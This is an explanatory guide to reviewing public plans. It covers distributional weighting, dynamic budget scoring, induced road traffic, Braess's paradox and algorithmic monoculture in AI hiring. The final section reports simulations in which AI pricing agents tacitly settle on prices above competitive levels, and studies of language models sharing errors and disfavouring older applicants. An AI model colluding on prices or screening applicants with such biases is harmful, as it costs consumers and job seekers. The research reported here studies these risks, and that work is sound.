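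EPA had said in the first paragraph of its press release that the standard would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032. Spread over about 340 million Americans, that is a risk of about 13 in a million each, which no one would notice in their own life. A planner who distrusts the dollar values can still report the number of people exposed, the added risk to each and the expected deaths, with a range for the last two. If she can't estimate the deaths, she should write "unknown" in that row of the table, because a reader will take an empty or missing row to mean zero.

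## Showing who gains and who bears the losses

Once a planner has put a value on each effect, she usually adds them up and reports the net benefit, which is the total gains minus the total losses. The figure is the same whoever gets what. Suppose a plan gives a million people $50 each and costs 500 people $60,000 each:

gains = 1,000,000 × $50 = $50 million

losses = 500 × $60,000 = $30 million

net benefit = $50 million − $30 million = $20 million

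A summary could accurately report a net benefit of $20 million without mentioning that 500 people may lose more than a year's income. The figure would be the same if a million people each gained $50 and lost $30, so that everyone came out ahead.

Robinson, Hammitt and Zeckhauser (2016), in *Attention to Distribution in U.S. Regulatory Analyses*, explain why economists accept such a figure. The strictest standard would approve a plan only if it made someone better off and nobody worse off, but almost every plan harms somebody. Nicholas Kaldor in 1939 and John Hicks soon afterwards proposed a looser standard, now called the Kaldor-Hicks test. A plan passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers fully and still be better off. In the example, each winner could pay $30 to compensate the 500 losers in full and still keep $20. The test doesn't require the winners to pay, so the plan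 passes even if each keeps the whole $50.

The test also assumes that moving the money costs nothing. If collecting $30 from each of a million people cost more than $20 per person, compensation would use up the entire gain.

### Weighting by income

One way to bring distribution into the total is to count a dollar for more when it goes to or comes from a poorer person, because an extra dollar usually matters more to someone who has few. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews major federal rules, gave agencies a formula for this in OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023):

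weight = (group's income ÷ reference income)^(−*e*)

The reference income is the national median. The elasticity, *e*, sets how quickly the value of a dollar falls as income rises, and OMB recommended 1.4. If the 500 losers earn half the reference income, each dollar they lose counts as 0.5^(−1.4), or about $2.64, so their $30 million loss counts as about $79 million. If the winners earn the reference income, each dollar they gain counts as $1, and the plan goes from a net gain of $20 million to a net loss of about $29 million.

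| Losers' income | Weight | Weighted losses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the reference income | 2.64 | $79 million | −$29 million |
| Equal to it | 1.00 | $30 million | +$20 million |
| Twice as high | 0.38 | $11 million | +$39 million |

The plan breaks even when the losers earn about 69% of the reference income. If they earn half the reference income, the result is negative for any elasticity above about 0.74, which includes both OMB's 1.4 and the British government's 1.3.

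Income weights still leave out part of what is troubling about the example, because they reflect how poor the losers are but not how much each of them loses. If 600,000 people on half the reference income lost $50 each, the total loss would again be $30 million and the weighted result −$29 million.

OMB pointed out that the ordinary method also uses weights, since it counts every dollar equally. Agencies had also long used the same value of a statistical life for rich and poor, so OMB told them not to weight that figure again.

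The guidance applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2025), a former official who worked on the first weighted analysis in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, recalls that the Food and Drug Administration published it in 2024. On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), directing OMB to revoke the guidance and bring back the 2003 version, which OMB did in February. The 2003 version doesn't mention income weights, but under it agencies should describe separately how benefits and costs fall on different groups.

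### How often official analyses show who pays

Agencies have mostly ignored that request. Robinson and colleagues read the analyses for 24 major American health, safety and environmental rules reviewed between October 2009 and September 2013. Every analysis gave national totals for costs and benefits. Three, all for air pollution rules, estimated how the reductions in health risk were divided among groups such as income bands, but none showed how the costs were divided among groups of people.

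The analyses did report costs to industry, but a firm can pass a cost on to its customers through higher prices, to its workers through lower wages or to its owners through lower profits. A reviewer who reads "Cost to manufacturers: $30 million" therefore can't tell who will be poorer.

Larger counts also found that few analyses give net benefits for particular groups. *Incorporating Equity Concerns in Regulation*, by Cecot and Hahn, covered 187 American analyses from October 2003 to January 2021 and found two that gave the net benefits for a specific demographic group. *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?*, by Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu (2026), covered 907 analyses from the United States, Britain and the European Union between 2016 and 2020 and found only three that gave net benefits for a group. Two of the three were American, probably the same two as in the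 earlier count. They concerned a rule on methane from oil and gas wells on tribal lands and the later withdrawal of that rule.

Some of the 907 plans may have had no important effects on distribution, so the low count doesn't prove that hundreds of analysts were negligent. Robinson and colleagues suggest that agencies may also fear exposing problems that would delay a rule, though agency staff would not discuss this on the record. Revesz (2018), in *Regulation and Distribution*, blames weak enforcement, because presidents have ordered agencies to consider distribution but nobody in the executive branch makes them.

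Income weights are almost as rare as estimates of net benefits by group. Cecot and colleagues found them in five of the 907 analyses, all British, although the British Treasury has recommended weights since 2003. Weights can mislead if they are applied only to benefits. In one of the five analyses, officials estimated in 2020 that a higher minimum wage would cost businesses £1.7 billion and give workers a weighted benefit of £2 billion. They weighted the workers' gains but not the businesses' costs, some of which might reach poor households through higher prices. They also assumed that no significant number of workers would lose their jobs. OMB's guidance required the same weights for benefits and costs, and a reviewer should check that they were used whenever a summary reports a weighted total.

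### Chinese imports and American factory towns

China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 3.1% in 1991 to 17.6% in 2015. Economists knew that some American workers would lose their jobs, but most expected the harm to spread thinly. They assumed a furniture worker in North Carolina could move to another industry or city, so the loss would show up as slightly lower wages for similar workers everywhere.

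*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) compares commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people live and work, that made goods China began to export with zones that did not. The competition stopped intensifying around 2010, yet the exposed zones still had lower employment and income in 2019. Over the whole period, import competition cut the share of working-age people in manufacturing jobs by an estimated 1.54 percentage points, or 55% of the actual fall. About 86% of that loss became a fall in the share of people with any job.

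Few people moved away. Autor and colleagues found net departures only among immigrants and American-born adults aged 25 to 39. Bertrand (2021) wrote in *Comments and Discussion* that the expected adjustment through migration "broadly failed to occur". Government payments replaced only a small part of the lost income.

Comparing zones shows which places did worse than others, but not whether any place was worse off than it would have been without the trade. To estimate that, Autor and colleagues had to assume how much everyone gained from the trade, mainly through cheaper goods, and they tried three figures.

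| Assumed gain in real income | Zones left worse off | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 223 | 32.8% |
| 0.44% | 173 | 15.9% |
| 1.25% | 82 | 6.3% |

The lowest figure comes from economic models of the whole country, and the highest from a study of consumer prices. The number of losers is therefore very uncertain, but even under the most generous assumption, about one American in sixteen lived in a zone that lost on average. The estimate of lost income by 2019 was also only marginally significant, though the estimates for periods ending in 2014 to 2018 were firmer.

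Even the national gain is open to dispute. Autor and colleagues cite one model that assumes trade between regions is costly, in which average real income fell by 0.35%. Some critics argue that automation would have closed the factories anyway. Autor and colleagues reply that the zones most exposed to automation were mostly different from those most exposed to imports, and that technological change did not suddenly speed up after 2001.

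In 2025 the three economists, with Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler, published a study that followed individual workers. It found that total employment in the exposed places more than recovered after 2010. But the new jobs, many of them in low-paid services, went mainly to young adults and immigrants entering work there, and the original factory workers never fully recovered their lost earnings. A summary that gave only the number of jobs in each place would have shown a recovery and omitted these workers' losses.

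The losses show that a government relying on workers to adjust needed a plan for those who could not, but they do not show that the United States should have blocked the imports. Autor and colleagues say few economists would draw that conclusion, and note that the later tariffs on China raised prices without adding jobs in the protected industries.

### Correcting the losses through taxes

Many economists would leave distribution out of the analysis of each plan, choose the plan with the largest net benefit, and then help poorer people through taxes and cash payments. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School gave the best-known argument for this in 1994. They argued that a legal rule favouring low earners discourages people from earning more, just as a tax does, but also distorts the activity it regulates, so the government could achieve the same redistribution with less distortion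 through taxes.

Suppose a flood wall would cost median-income taxpayers $200,000 and save a household on half the median income $100,000 in damage. With OMB's income weights, the benefit counts as $264,000, so the wall passes a cost-benefit test. But if the taxpayers gave the household $150,000 instead, both would be $50,000 better off than with the wall. Viscusi (2024), in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function*, warns that weighting property losses could create substantial inefficiencies of this kind.

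The argument depends on somebody sending the $150,000. If nobody will, the choice is between the wall and nothing, and an official who cares about the household's welfare has a reason to build the wall. Robinson and colleagues note how hard it is to reform the tax system, and adjusting it after every new rule would be expensive. The United States had a programme for workers displaced by imports, Trade Adjustment Assistance, but Autor and colleagues call it "far too small" to have reached most of them.

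Income taxes are also a poor way to help the particular people who lose from a plan. They can help low earners as a class, but the 500 people in the example would share that help with millions of others who lost nothing. Kaplow and Shavell were writing about income inequality, so this limits their argument but does not refute it. Defenders can add that people who lose from one plan may gain from the next. That is plausible for small losses, but a furniture worker who loses his career is unlikely to recover that loss through gains from unrelated rules.

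OMB's peer reviewers mostly opposed the weights, according to *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025). *Advice on Guidance Peer Review of Draft Circular A-4 Regulatory Analysis* recommends keeping the conventional total as the main estimate and any weighted figure as a supplement, because a single combined number can hide both how efficient a plan is and how its effects are distributed. This seems right for a reviewer, who needs both figures to see what the weights changed.

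Both sides need to know who loses. Someone who wants to compensate the losers through taxes or payments has to identify them first. If a summary relies on compensation to make a plan fair, the reviewer should ask who will pay, how much they will pay, and what obliges them to. Without answers, she should judge the plan as if nobody will pay.

### The table to request

The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, advises analysts to show decision-makers simply who gets what and who loses what, apart from the net benefit. A reviewer can ask for this as a table with one row per group. For the port expansion, it might look like this, with invented figures:

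| Group | People | Effect on each | Can they avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers in the region | 4,000,000 | Gain $5 a year | No need |
| New dock and warehouse workers | 1,500 | Gain $6,000 a year | Can refuse the job |
| Commuters | 600,000 | Lose 40 seconds a day | Some can travel earlier |
| Tenants in the next town | 12,000 | Lose $0 to $1,200 a year | Only by moving |
| Landlords in the next town | 3,000 | Gain $0 to $4,800 a year | No need |
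| Pilots and crane crews at the smaller harbours | 300 | Lose $25,000 a year | Few similar jobs nearby |
| Fishers in the bay | 80 | Lose up to $30,000 a year | No other fishing grounds in reach |

The rent increases would cancel out in a net-benefit figure, because the landlords gain exactly what the tenants lose. The last two rows cover only 380 people, who together could lose nearly $10 million a year.

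The planner's choice of groups can also hide losses. If she reported the 500 losers in the first example as part of a county of 100,000 people, their losses of $60,000 each would appear as an average loss of $300 per person. The reviewer should ask her to split any group in which some people lose far more than others, and to identify the people who bear a cost, instead of writing "industry", wherever she can trace it to them.

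The last column needs evidence, since economists were wrong about how easily factory workers would move. The planner could find out how many harbour crew members are over 50, how many own homes they would struggle to sell, and whether the enlarged port will hire them. If it will, the reviewer can make those jobs a condition of approval.

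## Estimating how people will change their behaviour

Any table of winners and losers depends on guesses about how people will react. Economists expected displaced American factory workers to find jobs elsewhere, but most never recovered what they had lost. A planner can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that nobody will react.

Suppose smokers in one country buy 1 billion packs of cigarettes a year and pay $1 in tax on each. The government proposes to raise the tax to $2. A purely static estimate holds behaviour fixed, so it predicts another $1 billion a year. If the higher price cuts sales by 10%, the government will collect $2 on 900 million packs, and the gain will be only $800 million. A dynamic estimate also includes changes in the size of the economy, for example because people who quit smoking stay healthy enough to work longer.

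Official US budget estimates account for some changes in behaviour, although American politicians often talk as if they were purely static. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what bills would cost, using figures from the Joint Committee on Taxation for most tax changes. According to CBO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its conventional estimates include the likely responses of people and institutions but hold the size of the economy fixed. Tax Policy Center's *What Are Dynamic Scoring and Dynamic Analysis* gives the examples of people smoking less after a tax rise and buying more health insurance when the government subsidises it. So the $800 million above is a conventional estimate. A dynamic estimate would also include any change in total output and its effect on the budget.

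The House of Representatives requires dynamic estimates, where practicable, for committee-approved bills with a gross budgetary effect of at least 0.25% of the country's output in any of the next ten years. Few bills have triggered the rule.

### The 2025 tax law with and without growth

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package of tax cuts and spending changes, became law on 4 July 2025. That May, House Speaker Mike Johnson complained that the official scorers did not give Republicans "any credit for the extraordinary economic growth" the bill would bring. In June, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) published a dynamic estimate, which includes a bill's effects on the economy, and the estimated cost rose, according to Reason's *The Big Beautiful Bill Will Require Even More Borrowing Than Previously Thought* (2025). Growth would reduce deficits by $85 billion over 2025–2034, but the bill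 would also raise interest rates and add $441 billion to the interest on debt the government already expected to have, according to CBO's text as reproduced by the Dreier Roundtable. The House had passed the bill in May, before this estimate was published.

CBO published its dynamic estimate of the final law in February 2026, seven months after the law took effect. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for smaller deficits, compares it with the conventional estimate in *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion*.

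| Effect on deficits, 2025–2034 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lower revenue | +$4.5 trillion |
| Lower spending | −$1.1 trillion |
| Interest on the extra debt | +$0.7 trillion |
| **Conventional total, with interest** | **$4.1 trillion** |
| Budget gains from a larger economy | −$280 billion |
| Cost of higher interest rates | +$405 billion |
| **Dynamic total** | **$4.2 trillion** |

The $4.7 trillion in CRFB's title covers 2026–2035.

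Johnson was right that growth would bring in money, but a small rise in interest rates is expensive for a government with large debts. The US government owes the public about $32 trillion, judging by CBO's February budget outlook (CBO, 2026). If the law raises interest rates by 0.12 percentage points, near the middle of CBO's range for later years, that debt will cost about $38 billion more a year once the Treasury has replaced its old loans with new ones.

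By long-standing convention, official cost estimates also leave out interest on the extra debt a bill creates. The conventional estimate of $3.4 trillion therefore omitted about $700 billion in interest. That is more than five times the $125 billion difference between the conventional and dynamic totals, although the political argument was mostly about growth.

### Assumptions about work, saving and debt

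A dynamic estimate needs an assumption about how people's working hours will change when they keep more of their pay. Some will work longer because each hour earns them more, while others will work less because they can afford the same life with fewer hours. Economists summarise the net response as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows a 1% change in another. If the elasticity of labour supply is 0.2, a 10% rise in take-home wages makes people work 2% more.

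The effect of a tax cut on saving is uncertain for the same reason. A lower tax on interest and dividends makes saving more rewarding, but it also lets people reach a savings target while putting less aside.

The Congressional Research Service's *Dynamic Scoring for Tax Legislation* (2025) shows how much these assumptions matter, using a simple model of an economy with a 25% income tax. With a labour elasticity of 0.1 and no response from savers, growth eventually recovers 3.3% of the revenue lost to an income tax cut. With a labour elasticity of 0.2 and a savings elasticity of 0.4, near the high end of older estimates, growth recovers 10.5%. Even if saving responds without limit, which is not plausible, the figure reaches only 20%. The extra capital takes decades to build up, so a ten-year budget would show little of that gain. The Service concludes that, under any reasonable estimate of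 these responses, growth would not make up for most of a tax cut's cost.

Those calculations leave out the effect of government debt. When the government borrows more, it competes with firms for savings and pushes up interest rates, so some firms cancel investments. In a working paper on its methods, CBO (2026) estimates that each extra percentage point of debt relative to the country's output eventually raises the interest rate on ten-year government bonds by almost 0.02 percentage points and cuts private investment by almost 0.1% a year. An extra ten points of debt would therefore cut investment by nearly 1%. The effect would be smaller if foreigners lent most of the money.

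CBO also has to assume how quickly households spend a tax cut. It treats some households as unable to borrow or save, so they spend every extra dollar in the year they get it. The rest spend 2 cents for each dollar added to their expected lifetime income. The share of households in each group affects the estimated boost to the economy in the first years.

### Dynamic estimates that flatter a plan

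Forecasters reached very different estimates for the same law because they had so many assumptions to choose from. CRFB compares CBO's estimate with those of university groups at Yale and Pennsylvania, two Washington research organisations (the Tax Policy Center and the Tax Foundation) and the president's Council of Economic Advisers.

| Forecaster | Effect of economic changes on deficits, 2025–2034 |
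|---|---|
| Budget Lab at Yale | $1.6 trillion higher |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | $420 billion higher, excluding interest |
| CBO | $125 billion higher |
| Tax Policy Center | $100 billion higher |
| Tax Foundation | $1 trillion lower |
| Council of Economic Advisers | $2.1 trillion lower |

CBO and the Tax Foundation both expect the law to raise output by about 0.7%, but their estimates of its budget effect differ by more than $1.1 trillion, partly because the Tax Foundation does not count how extra debt raises interest rates and slows growth. An estimate can therefore look more complete than a conventional one while including mainly the reactions that help the plan.

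*The One Big Beautiful Chart Book* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2025) presents its estimates in further ways that favour the bill. It reports that the bill, together with the growth it "helps unleash", would cut deficits by $755 billion compared with letting the 2017 tax cuts expire, or by $4.52 trillion compared with continuing them. The difference of about $3.8 trillion comes from changing the baseline. The chart book also gives totals that include tariffs, deregulation and other spending cuts, which raise the first figure to $5.11 trillion, but these totals don't show the effect of the bill alone.

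CRFB calls the Council's estimate of the law's dynamic effects "far outside of the mainstream". CRFB has its own cause to promote, but the Congressional Research Service's calculations also make it hard to believe that growth would recover more than the full cost of a large tax cut. Conversely, the bill's opponents may be tempted to quote only the Yale figure.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a more general reason to distrust such forecasts, now known as the Lucas critique. People's behaviour depends partly on the rules they expect to face, so a relationship measured under one policy may not hold under another.

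Suppose a permit office finds fraud in 1% of the applications it checks, and a manager proposes to stop checking because losing 1% would cost less than the inspectors' salaries. The 1% is the rate among applicants who thought somebody might check. Once they know nobody will, the rate could be 5% or 20%, and the office can't tell which from its records.

Lucas wrote about the models governments used to manage whole economies. In the 1960s, figures from several countries showed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some economists inferred that a government could create jobs by tolerating more inflation. During the 1970s, workers and firms came to expect high inflation and allowed for it in their wages and prices, and unemployment rose despite the high inflation.

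CBO faced a similar problem when it estimated how many people would work more after losing Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. It relied mainly on studies of people who had gained Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, and gave less weight to studies from before that law because people without Medicaid then had no subsidised insurance market to turn to. That adjustment was sensible, but people who lose insurance may not respond in exactly the opposite way to people who gain it.

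Many economists responded to Lucas by building models of people who plan their work and spending over a whole lifetime, hoping that people's underlying goals stay the same when policy changes. But the Congressional Research Service finds that many of these models imply much larger responses than studies of actual workers support, so a model that better explains why people react can still be worse at estimating the size of the reaction.

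The critique matters most when a plan changes a rule that people can exploit, or goes far beyond any policy in the data. It matters much less for a small rise in a cigarette tax that the government has already raised ten times. A reviewer can ask which policy was in force when analysts measured the response, and how far the new plan departs from it.

### More roads and more traffic

Roads offer better evidence than tax laws, because many cities have built them and analysts can count the vehicles. Widening a road speeds up traffic at first. Then people who used to avoid the rush hour go back to travelling in it, some households move further out, and hauliers send more lorries.

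*The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Duranton and Turner, 2011) compared 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. Traffic on interstate highways grew roughly in proportion to the length of their lanes, an elasticity of about 1. The extra traffic came from residents driving more, commercial vehicles and people moving to the area, with little diverted from other roads.

A simple comparison of cities could get cause and effect backwards, since governments may build roads where they expect traffic to grow. To avoid this, Duranton and Turner predicted each city's highways from the routes of explorers between 1835 and 1850, the railways of 1898 and an early plan of the interstate network. These old routes help explain where the highways are, but they should have little direct influence on how much people drive now. The results again indicated that roads cause traffic. The method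 would fail if, say, old railway cities had some other lasting feature that makes people drive more, although the researchers allowed for differences in population and geography.

For a road network that carries 10 million vehicle-miles a day,

extra traffic = elasticity × increase in capacity × existing traffic

If a plan adds 5% to capacity and the elasticity is 1, the extra traffic is 1 × 0.05 × 10,000,000, or 500,000 vehicle-miles a day. Earlier studies, mostly of a single state or a few neighbouring ones, generally found elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7.

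| Elasticity | Extra vehicle-miles a day | Change in traffic per lane |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody reacts) | 0 | −4.8% |
| 0.3 | 150,000 | −3.3% |
| 0.7 | 350,000 | −1.4% |
| 1 | 500,000 | None |

If planners assume nobody will react, their summary reports the first row. If the elasticity is 1, traffic grows until each lane carries as much as before, and the promised relief disappears. (In some networks, a new road can slow everybody down even with no extra traffic, which is known as Braess's paradox.) The new lanes still benefit the people who make the extra trips, but the planner then has to justify the road by the value of those trips and count their pollution, instead of promising shorter journeys.

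Environmental reviews of highway expansions have often failed to estimate how much extra driving the new lanes will cause. *Environmental Reviews Fail to Accurately Analyze Induced Vehicle Travel* (Volker, Lee and Handy, 2021) examined the reviews of five highway expansions in California. Two never discussed the extra traffic. Three gave an estimate, but two of those estimates were about a tenth or less of what the researchers' own calculator predicted. Only two reviews analysed the effect in detail, and both did so in reply to comments, so the analysis might never have appeared without them. Five projects are too few to represent the whole state, and the researchers compared the reviews with their calculator, not with traffic counts after the lanes opened. The comparison does show that the reviews differed greatly from published research.

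### The dispute over the elasticity

The number matters a great deal in California because the state now treats extra driving as an environmental harm, and agencies that cause it must offset it or risk losing approval. *Induced Travel Estimation Revisited* (Manville 2024) cites an example from the calculator in which 20 extra lane-miles around Riverside and San Bernardino add about 100 million vehicle-miles a year. Offsetting that much driving could make the road unaffordable.

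The argument is also old. Access Magazine's *Induced Travel Studies Inducing Bad Investments* describes how environmentalists delayed the San Francisco Bay Area's five-year transport programme by suing on the grounds that it ignored induced traffic.

In 2023 a regional planning agency asked a panel of experts whether an elasticity of 1 was right for new toll lanes that carpools can also use. The panel, which Manville chaired, included Duranton and Handy, whose work was in dispute. Its members couldn't agree even about ordinary free lanes. Most of the academics accepted the figure, but most of the practitioners doubted it. The doubters thought that one number could not reflect local conditions, and asked why the calculator left out older studies with lower results. Some also pointed out that driving had been falling in many places.

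Manville answers that last objection well. Total driving can fall because of fuel prices or home working while each new lane still attracts as much traffic as it would have before. He accepts that individual projects will differ from the average, but argues that a planner using a lower figure should give a specific reason why her road is different. He concludes that a figure of 1 is appropriate for ordinary lanes. He found no studies of how much driving new toll lanes cause, and theory could support a higher or lower figure for them.

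This is a reasonable rule for a state that has to judge hundreds of roads. For a single road, a reviewer should also see the result with a lower elasticity, because an average is little help in judging how far one project might depart from it. Several panel members on both sides also objected to treating all extra driving as harm.

### Reactions that are smaller than people claim

Critics of a plan sometimes assume that people's reactions will cancel its whole benefit. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find more uses for cheaper power. Economists call the part of an expected energy saving that is lost to increased use the rebound effect. If a new car uses 20% less fuel per mile, a driver who used 1,000 litres a year would need 800 to cover the same distance. If she drives 3% further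 because it is cheaper, she will use 824, and the rebound is 24 litres of the expected 200-litre saving, or 12%.

In *The rebound effect is overplayed* (2013), Gillingham and colleagues reported that people's direct reactions to greater efficiency typically cancel 5% to 30% of the expected energy savings, and at most 60% once effects on the wider economy are included. A 2021 review by Brockway and colleagues was less optimistic, concluding that the economy-wide rebound may exceed half of the expected savings. Neither paper shows that efficiency generally saves nothing, but individual programmes can fail. Davis, Fuchs and Gertler (2014) studied a Mexican programme that subsidised new appliances, and found that new refrigerators saved households about a quarter as much electricity as planners had predicted, while new air conditioners increased electricity use.

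Risk compensation is the similar idea that people take more risks when they feel safer. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car-safety rules had not reduced deaths, because better-protected drivers drove more dangerously and killed more pedestrians. Cohen and Einav tested this in 2003 with data on seat-belt laws. They found that wearing belts reduced total traffic deaths, though by less than the government had claimed, and found no evidence that belts made drivers careless.

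### Testing the plan against the range of reactions

A reviewer should therefore look for measurements of how people responded before she ignores a reaction or assumes that it will defeat the plan. Few voters in the tax experiment allowed enough for other people's reactions, so it helps to write those reactions down.

Suppose the port authority adds a 5% widening of the region's motorways to its plan, at a cost of $15 million a year. According to the plan's summary, this will end a daily 40-second delay for 600,000 commuters. At $20 an hour over 250 working days, the time saved would be worth about $33 million a year.

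The reviewer first lists who can react and what each would gain. Commuters who now leave home early could sleep longer. Bus passengers could get to work faster by car, families could buy cheaper houses further out, and warehouse companies could serve more customers from the same site. Each has a good reason to use the new lanes, so an elasticity of zero is not credible.

She then looks up the range of measured responses, which for roads runs from about 0.3 to 1. If the time saved shrinks roughly in line with the relief in traffic per lane, about $23 million a year remains at an elasticity of 0.3, $10 million at 0.7 and nothing at 1. The widening breaks even at an elasticity of about 0.55, so its benefits exceed its costs only below that.

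If the widening fails at the unfavourable end, she does not have to reject it. She can ask the planner for evidence that this road will attract less traffic than most, for an estimate of what the extra trips are worth, or about tolls. The members of Manville's panel who were present at the end agreed that agencies could avoid the dispute if the law let them put tolls or carpool rules on existing lanes instead of building new ones.

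For many plans, such as new toll lanes, nobody has measured how people respond. The reviewer can still calculate the break-even point and ask whether a response of that size is plausible. She should do the same for any response the plan depends on. If a tax cut is affordable only when growth recovers half its cost, and measured responses suggest growth would recover about a tenth, the planner has to explain why this tax cut would recover five times as much.

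## Testing a plan against the plans of others, including other AI systems

Other planners react to a plan, just as commuters and hauliers do. Suppose three ports on the same coast each propose a deeper channel, and each forecasts in its plan summary that it will handle 60% of the region's containers. Any one port might manage this if the other two stayed as they are. If all three dredge, they will have built for 180% of the region's containers, and many berths will stand empty. A reviewer who inferred that the plans were sound together because each was sound alone would commit the fallacy of composition.

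The value of each port's channel depends on what the other two ports build, so adding up the effects would not be enough here. A permit office can do that for eelgrass because the port and the ferry terminal each destroy a fixed area whatever the other does.

### A free road that slows everyone down

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess published the best-known example in 1968. In a common version, 4,000 drivers travel from the same start to the same destination by one of two routes. Each route has a narrow section, which takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it, and a wide section, which always takes 45 minutes. One route begins with its narrow section and the other ends with it. The drivers split evenly, so the trip takes

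2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes

Now the city opens a link, which takes no time to cross, between the midpoints of the two routes. A driver can use it to take both narrow sections and avoid both wide ones. The first to try it spends 20 minutes on each narrow section and arrives in 40 minutes, so others follow. If *x* drivers use the link and the rest stay evenly split, each narrow section carries 2,000 + *x*/2 drivers, which gives

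time using the link = 40 + *x*/100 minutes

time on an old route = 65 + *x*/200 minutes

| Drivers using the link | Time using the link | Time on an old route | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,500 | 65 | 77.5 | 69.7 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 85 | 80 |

The link is quicker for each driver no matter how many others use it, so all 4,000 take it and the trip takes 80 minutes. A driver who goes back to an old route needs 85 minutes: 40 on a narrow section shared with everyone else and 45 on a wide section. Nobody gains by changing route alone, although everyone would save 15 minutes if the city closed the link.

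A navigation system that planned each trip against current traffic would recommend the link to all 4,000 drivers, and a reviewer who checked the recommendations one at a time would approve every one. Whether the link does harm depends on how many drivers are in the network. With only 1,000, it would cut the trip from 50 minutes to 20, and it makes trips longer only when there are more than 3,000.

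### Many systems with the same errors

When many firms hand a decision to the same AI model, a flaw in the model affects all their decisions. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that monoculture can do harm even without an unexpected shock. In the paper's model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate shared algorithm.

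In an invented example of how this goes wrong, one of three candidates is good and the other two are equally poor. A human evaluator ranks the good one first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The algorithm ranks it first 55% of the time, second 26% and last 19%.

| Rankings used | Your chance of hiring the good candidate | The other firm's chance | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|---|
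| Both human | 41.3% | 41.3% | 82.5% |
| You use the algorithm, the other firm a human | 44.5% | 39.6% | 84.1% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40.5% | 40.5% | 81.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it, and both end up worse off than with their human evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe this as a version of Braess's paradox. If the algorithm ranks a poor candidate first, the firm that hires second has to take the next name on the same faulty list. A separate evaluator would have given another chance to a good candidate whom the algorithm ranked too low.

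The loss in this example is small, and there is a limit to how large it can get. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) studied a more general model with any number of firms and sources of advice. They proved that when each firm picks the source that suits it best, the people hired are worth, on average, at least half as much as those hired under the best combination of the available sources. The proof assumes that the advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than wrongly. If a bias makes wrong rankings sufficiently more likely than correct ones, the loss has no limit. The result also measures only the value of the people hired, so it does not account for the effect on applicants whom every firm rejects.

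Buying AI models from different vendors doesn't reliably prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

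The same researchers then simulated hiring with real résumés, where each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. When each firm could fill only one post, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if every firm used the same model, because the few who were favoured had several offers to choose from.

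In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) investigated where the shared errors come from. They asked ten open models to choose between pairs of invented applicants in 76 occupations, before and after the training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. The training made the models better at judging qualifications but also made their choices more alike. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. After training, this share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, sex and age, mostly because eight of the ten models had become less favourable to older applicants. An employer who tested only one of these models would have found a modest bias, but would not have learned that the other models were likely to reject the same applicants.

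Both hiring studies are simulations. They measured what real models choose, but not what happened to people looking for work.

### Pricing systems that adapt to one another

There is evidence from real markets that pricing algorithms affect one another. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) summarises a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations in places with two competing stations. Profit margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. A reviewer who tested the software at only one station would have missed this effect.

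Laboratory experiments show how prices can stay high without any agreement between sellers. A seller who undercuts a rival gains customers, but the rival may then cut its own price. Programs that learn or reason about this can settle on high prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" agents to maximise it over a short period.

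| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' prices than the other | 7% |
| A large model and a smaller one, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The high prices fell when the models differed in patience or data, but not when they differed in size, because the smaller model followed the larger one.

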